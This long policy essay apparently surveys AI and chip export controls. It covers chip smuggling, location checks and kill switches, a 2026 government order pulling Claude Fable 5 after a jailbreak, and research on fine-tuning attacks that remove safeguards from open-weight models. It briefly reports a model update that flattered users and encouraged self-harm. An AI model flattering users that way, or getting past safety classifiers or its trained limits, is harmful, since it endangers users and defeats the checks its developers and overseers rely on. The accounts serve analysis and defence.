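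Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He is probably right about the limits of a single company, but Nvidia could have done more. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if up to 50 of Nvidia's newest chips could not be located. Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. It later blocked other companies linked to the former executive, but may not have told the manufacturers that put its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia.

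### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company that can rent a chip abroad doesn't need to smuggle one. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so even an honest inspector would find nothing wrong.

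A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 333 B200s.

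That limit is low for a frontier laboratory, but it still allows serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. The same job would take about five months on 760 H200s, or somewhat less because H200s exchange data faster than the chips DeepSeek used.

The obvious way to evade the threshold is to split the work among several sites, so the rule counts data centres that share resources over a network as one system. That should catch most large training runs, because their chips have to communicate constantly. It will do less to restrict companies that only want to run finished models, because they can send different users' requests to unconnected data centres.

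Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned companies are exempt. It formally removes most of the 2025 diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, which the administration had abandoned in May 2025.

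Much will depend on what exporters "know". A seller in Taiwan may have a good idea who its customer is without knowing much about whom that customer will serve in two years. The data centre's operator does know whom it serves, but if it is foreign and has no plans to buy more American chips, it has less reason to fear the Commerce Department.

### What scarcity did to Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. It put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and failed experiments. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it and had the H100's full arithmetic speed, so V3 is good evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn. It is weak evidence about the stricter limits that followed, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

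The limit still constrained the model's design. Because H800s exchange data slowly, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. V3 also contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, spread across different machines, and the engineers restricted each fragment of text to experts on at most four of them. These measures worked well, but they used scarce engineering time and about 15% of each chip's processing units.

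Laboratories that want to grow face a harder problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips.

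Liang wants the limits lifted, so he may have exaggerated, but his complaint fits with other evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced a complete working attack on none of 41 software flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. A shortage of chips is only one possible reason for this gap, and nobody can say how much smaller the gap would be if China could buy chips freely. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports make the effect of the foreign limits even harder to estimate, because they now cause some of the shortage.

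The controls also hurt Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders after the April 2025 halt. Less visibly, it lost business to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which gained large buyers with an urgent reason to make their chips work. Nvidia, which wants the world to build on American hardware, and its critics in Congress disagree mainly about whether those chipmakers would have caught up anyway. The Chinese government had wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of the shift, but they probably helped persuade Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products, to switch.

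### Limits enforced by the chip itself

If inspectors can't track the chips, perhaps the chips can supply the information themselves. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply within five milliseconds would therefore show that the chip is not in China.

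Relaying the message through another computer only adds delay. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. It is also imprecise near borders, since ordinary network delays are longer than the time light takes to cross the Taiwan Strait. A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because a bad connection can cause the same delay. Still, this check would have been much harder to fool than an inspector looking at a replica server.

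The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. Exporters would have to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Installation was optional when Nvidia first described the software in late 2025, and smugglers presumably would not install it.

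Other proposals would make chips stop working without continued authorization. With metering, a chip counts its operations and stops when it has used up a prepaid allowance. With licensing, it needs a new digitally signed permit every few weeks, and the issuer can withhold the permit from a chip that has gone missing. Either system can disable a smuggled chip without sending it a command, because the chip stops unless its allowance or permit is renewed.

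The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a second processor built into each AI device. This processor would check what the AI chip is doing, prove to outsiders that the chip has followed certain rules, and block work that breaks them. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both, and the device would disable itself if someone tried to open the enclosure. Governments could update the rules by agreement, so the same hardware might also help enforce a treaty.

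A Chinese buyer would have to trust that an American guarantee processor contained no hidden access, and Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the NSA rigged the random number generator Dual EC as a reason for doubt. One of their solutions is to have each rival bloc supply its own guarantee processor and to lock the device if the two disagree. They suggest that this might raise the overhead from about 5% to 10% of the device's cost.

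They would also have inspectors take apart one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%. These inspections are reasonable protection against an illegal training run, which needs thousands of chips, but poor protection against theft of a finished model, which may take only one altered device. The plan includes other safeguards, such as cameras in the factories and random assignment of devices to customers. None of them helps with the millions of chips that companies have already installed without such a processor. Governments would have to register those chips or wait for them to wear out.

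### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down this way. China also had a commercial motive, since doubts about Nvidia help Huawei.

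Nvidia replied within days that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and should never contain them. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning and argued that a hidden control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find. It also rejected the comparison with features that locate or erase a phone remotely, because the phone's owner chooses to turn them on.

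This is a strong objection to a secret or compulsory off switch, which intruders could take over as they did the wiretap function in Athens. It is weaker against a location check, in which a chip reveals roughly where it is by signing a random number. An attacker who abused that function would learn little beyond the chip's rough location. Nvidia treated the two ideas as more alike than they are, although buyers may reasonably fear that one will lead to the other.

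The episode also shows that the mere prospect of a built-in weakness can reduce sales. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, and the H20 had no known tracking function, but Nvidia still had to defend the product to a regulator that could discourage people from buying it.

### A limit that Nvidia built and lost

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its chips for a particular purpose. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. On 25 February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter, software that detected the pattern of calculations typical of Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. A company spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

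The limiter lasted less than three weeks, until mid-March 2021, when Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally switched it off. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. In May it began selling cards with an improved limiter. By August a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70% of the cards' normal mining speed, and other programs used the idle capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. NBMiner restored full speed in May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter soon after.

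The test was hard in some respects. Millions of people owned the cards, could experiment at home and could earn more by mining faster. Nvidia was protecting its supply of cards for gamers, and might have tried harder to enforce a national-security rule. In another respect the test was easy, because Ethereum mining is a single, unchanging calculation. AI training can take many forms, and a chip designed to recognise it would have to distinguish it from weather forecasting, scientific simulation and running a finished model.

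Nvidia reduced the performance of the H800 and the H20 before selling them, so the limits do not depend on recognising what the customer is doing. There is no well-known case of a buyer restoring the lost performance. Such fixed limits slow harmless work as much as dangerous work. Chinese companies got round them by buying more chips, writing better software, renting machines abroad or paying smugglers for unrestricted chips.

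## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A slowed-down chip is slow at every task, but a company that runs its product on its own servers can restrict it one request at a time and tighten the restrictions after release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with such restrictions. Three days later, the US government concluded that they were too weak and used export law to cut off every foreign user.

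### One model in two editions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, because it was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for danger. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The classifiers also looked for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers.

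Anthropic reported that requests went to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable performed practically as well as Mythos in the rest. Biologists would have gotten Opus 4.8 far more often than accountants, because Anthropic sent it most requests about biology and chemistry. The company was no longer sure that blocking a short list of bioweapons questions was enough.

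Netscape's browser had also come in a strong and a weak edition, but users could unlock the weak one with the Fortify program. Fable's users could not do the same, because the model and its classifiers ran on servers they could not alter. They could only look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic kept 30 days of traffic from both models to detect such attempts, although it admitted that this policy harmed its relationships with customers. Netscape's export edition was weak for everything its foreign users did, whereas Fable was weak only on certain subjects, for users at home and abroad.

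### Missed dangers and false alarms

A 40-bit key weakens the encryption of every message by the same known amount, whereas a classifier evaluates each request separately and can mistakenly let a dangerous one through or stop a harmless one. Classifiers usually give each request a score, and the developer sets the score at which the system intervenes. A stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

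Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It will block 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 200 is dangerous.

Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so that a user who gets slightly past them still obtains little of use to an attacker. The company calls this a safety margin, and Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Dianne Penn, one of the company's heads of product, acknowledged on launch day that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases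 Mythos-level model for general use*.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at the time that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and promised only to make them slow and costly to find. Someone would therefore have to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before the product has to come off the market, and the government had published no standard for this.

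### From launch to shutdown and back

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but is also a competitor. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

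The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m., and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). It was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable in the United States, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut out everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

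The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a chip has a serial number and a delivery address, while a user of a hosted model has only an account and an email address. The registration form did not ask for nationality, and cheap software can disguise a user's location. Knowing the location would not have been enough anyway, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer in San Francisco. Even a passport check could not have stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreign colleague.

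On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski say the exemption also covered the company's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company starts collecting this data, it could obey a similar future order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, but officials might also be more willing to issue such an order because it would affect fewer voters.

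### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a presidential science adviser who had earlier run the White House's AI policy, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a way round the guardrails that separated Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks thought it strange for Anthropic to call the jailbreak minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

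Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. The government had helped test the safeguards before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and had not objected. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

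The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials looked at the model behind the classifiers, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell without them. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that a weaker model can find the same flaws, because jailbreaking it would not unlock anything more dangerous. But the argument works only if the reported method, or some extension of it, could have reached Mythos's more dangerous abilities. The administration published no evidence that it could, and Anthropic found that the jailbreak had not reached them.

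In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, also cites a New York Times finding that some of the government officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. If GPT-5.5 did have them, the administration's case was weak by its own standard, since it did not restrict that model.

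Some people suspected other motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that breaking with the company had been right. Sacks denied any connection. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. The public record does not show which of these concerns mattered most, and the suspicion of a grudge is hard to dispel because the letter was secret and gave no reasons.

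### What the tests found

After the shutdown, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and others. The jailbreak had led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including GPT-5.4 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

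These results are directly relevant to foreign availability, because anyone who wanted what the report described could still have got it on the night of the shutdown from an American competitor or from a Chinese company that the order did not bind. They are less informative about Fable's other abilities, which these tasks were too easy to measure.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a good result against one known method, but the next jailbreak will use a different one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added safety justifies the false alarms. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, as the company maintained, the fix inconvenienced programmers and added very little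 safety.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a national security threat. CAISI is also small for such work. According to Rasser, it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

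Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account of the tests, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would give the government something definite to cite in an order. But the companies drafting it will be subject to it, which gives them a reason to set a high threshold for a recall.

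### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department had previously sent "is informed" letters to chip companies to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign person. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain what connection such users had to a customer in Canada.

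The larger problem is that export law applies only to exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a question from abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers several things the government might claim to control. The model's weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

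The government could instead argue that some answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a working plan for a cyberattack might qualify. That theory would support a ban on certain answers, but not easily a ban on all of them, unless the classifiers are so unreliable that only blocking everything is safe. The letter also named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

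That leaves access itself, which the order cut off. The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that Fable users receive none because they never see the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

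Distillation is probably the government's best reply. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce part of a model's ability from enough of its answers, then giving the laboratory access to the model amounts to giving it some of the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. This is a fair reading of the rule, although distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to it, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

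Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that no statute authorised the order and that the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide such an important question. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

Christakis persuasively explains why the government used a law about foreigners to address a jailbreak that an American could use just as well. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, but no American law let them order that immediately. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export control was the closest usable tool, and it came with a rule about nationality. Because Anthropic could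 not separate its users by nationality, the order led to the models being withdrawn from everyone, as officials had originally wanted. Bills now before Congress would let the government block models directly.

The order may have changed companies' behaviour even if it was unlawful. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", because no developer would now want to defy the White House. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days for new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Later in June, according to reports cited by HSF Kramer, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

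### What the shutdown cost

The people hurt most by the order were often the defenders it was supposed to protect. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris argued that defenders need models that can find flaws to keep up with attackers. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 from the Glasswing members, whom Anthropic had chosen for defensive work.

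The order covered a French or British engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. A former US official told the New York Times that it was "absurd" to allow sales of advanced chips to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work lost them in the middle of tasks, and Legion told the court that the loss was threatening its survival. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have limited the damage for most customers.

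The longer-term damage is a loss of trust in American models. Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, and French politicians across the political spectrum called for European alternatives. Christakis thinks they misread the episode, since Americans lost the models too and nothing suggests that the US government was targeting Europe. But buyers still have reason to worry about depending on American models, because an accidental shutdown does as much harm as a deliberate one. Rasser expects such shutdowns to push developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable.

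### The degraded GPS signal

The United States had earlier controlled a service that the whole world used. A GPS receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by timing their signals. Until May 2000, under a policy called Selective Availability, the US military deliberately varied the timing of the civilian signal. The signals travel 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so tiny changes put civilian positions off by up to 100 metres. Military receivers had the keys to remove the error.

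Civilian users learned to remove most of the error as well. An operator set up a receiver at a precisely surveyed point, compared its known position with the one GPS gave, and broadcast a correction by radio to other receivers in the area. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships while the Defense Department was still degrading the signal.

This trick worked because the error was nearly the same for every receiver in a region, and anyone with a surveyed point could measure it. A user whom Fable passes to Opus 4.8 cannot recover Fable's answer this way, because the weaker answer is not the stronger one plus a known error. In that respect, the operator of a hosted model controls its product more firmly than the Pentagon controlled the accuracy of GPS.

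The US military could not stop other governments from launching satellites. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. They stress that the mere possibility of losing the GPS signal was enough to motivate even Europe, an ally of Washington for decades. Prestige and commercial hopes also played a part. Galileo did not begin service until December 2016, more than sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the signal, which suggests that governments can keep fearing a cut-off after the policy that caused the fear has ended.

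Most countries would find it harder to copy this strategy with AI. A navigation system remains useful for decades once in orbit, while a frontier model is soon out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such models. They think most states can realistically aim to run models on their own computers, including open-weight ones made elsewhere, but not to train models that rival the best.

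### The December dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 the government's attention turned to what the laboratories were discovering with their models, rather than what the models might do for users. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses, and on 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to those standards.

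VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration had also asked the laboratories to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The article likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause. Nobody has published the terms of any request, so outsiders cannot tell what research it would cover, how long a pause would last or whether a laboratory had complied.

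The joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. These safeguards will face a severe form of the same problem as Fable's classifiers. A cryptographer checking whether a cipher is safe does the same mathematics as an attacker trying to break it, so it will often be impossible to tell the purpose of a request from its wording.

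Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, including time to repair systems before details come out. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and a pause would stop only the friendly experts. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but most academic cryptographers would make the same argument about open testing.

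The findings support Goldwasser's view on containment. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, so a third laboratory could well do the same, and it might not report to the NSA. A short delay could still be useful because replacing encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and have brought their plans forward by years, but they do not expect to finish replacing the affected encryption in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Most other organisations will probably take longer.

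## Limits built into models that anyone can download

When someone found a way past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and installed it on its own servers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot do this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o, a hosted model, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

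A developer can supply a classifier along with the weights, but users can leave it off. A legally required limit would therefore have to be in the weights themselves. Users can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data.

### Refusal, unlearning and filtered data

Most developers use refusal training, in which they show the model examples of dangerous requests and adjust its weights until it tends to decline them. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. Such training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally.

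Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after its main training. The developer alters the weights to disrupt the model's handling of one subject while trying to preserve everything else. With data filtering, the developer removes the dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Filtering has to come before the most expensive stage of training, so if the filter missed something, the developer may have to start again.

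### How refusal training and unlearning held up

Researchers measure a limit's durability by how many steps of further training it survives. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights once. Developers of new safeguards often report that their methods survived thousands of hostile examples. But when other researchers re-tested these safeguards, the best lasted several hundred steps and standard methods often failed within dozens, according to Casper and colleagues.

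*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0, for no useful help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its ability to reason is not very dangerous.

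Every model ended up above 0.74 under the worst attack. The ordinary Llama model reached 0.88, and the best of the hardened versions, TAR, reached 0.76. The hardening that produced this small improvement also made the model much less capable. Before anyone had tampered with it, TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the ordinary version. Most questions on that test have ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%. Some of the loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

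Most of the models tested were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but in preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, so they might stop careless users or people who give up quickly. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakened the safeguards. A company that adapted a model to answer its customers' questions could therefore remove a legally required limit by accident, and lawmakers would have to decide who was responsible.

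### Models that never learned the material

Data filtering has done much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. A more selective version used a classifier to restore harmless documents during the last part of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

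The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what the unlearning methods in the same study withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly reversed the unlearning in the models treated that way. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

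This is the best result so far for a limit in published weights, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text the models originally learned from. The further training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more, but they think suitable text is harder to get than computing time. Their own attack used an existing research collection that, with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create. A comparable collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. The need for that expertise might well stop an amateur, but a government with a weapons programme already employs the experts.

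Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up some French from occasional phrases in English documents, so a model can learn from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

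Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. The largest model did little better than guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but nobody knows whether this trend continues at much larger sizes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Woodward and Rogoyski, over 1,500 times as many as the largest model in this study.

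However, Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They report that filtering seems to work for broad scientific fields but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

It is also unclear whether filtering could limit hacking, the ability that worried officials in June. A model trained without text on how software mishandles memory would probably write worse software and be less useful to defenders. Biology has a milder version of the same problem. The test that O'Brien and colleagues used includes questions about viruses that doctors use in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. A law would have to specify how much of that knowledge a model may have, and O'Brien and colleagues avoided the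 issue by adopting an existing test as the definition.

Even with an agreed definition, an inspector would have to attack the model before release, because its original answers show little about what it would do after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release. If the inspector's attack failed, someone might still find a better one once the weights were public.

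### Knowledge supplied from outside

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, as did the ordinary one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them, and many AI products can look up facts on the web.

An unlearning method called circuit breaking made the models worse at using text the testers supplied, so it complemented filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

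The usual reply is that a person who can give the model the right paper could have read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about a single easy question, but it is less reassuring about a long project, in which somebody has to know what to look for and which papers to believe. Human experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues expect models that know a subject to search it better too, but they had found no direct test of this on large models. If they are right, filtering would still limit a model with access to the whole web.

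This weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because a company could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and then let approved scientists connect it to a restricted library. But users of an open-weight model can attach any library they like.

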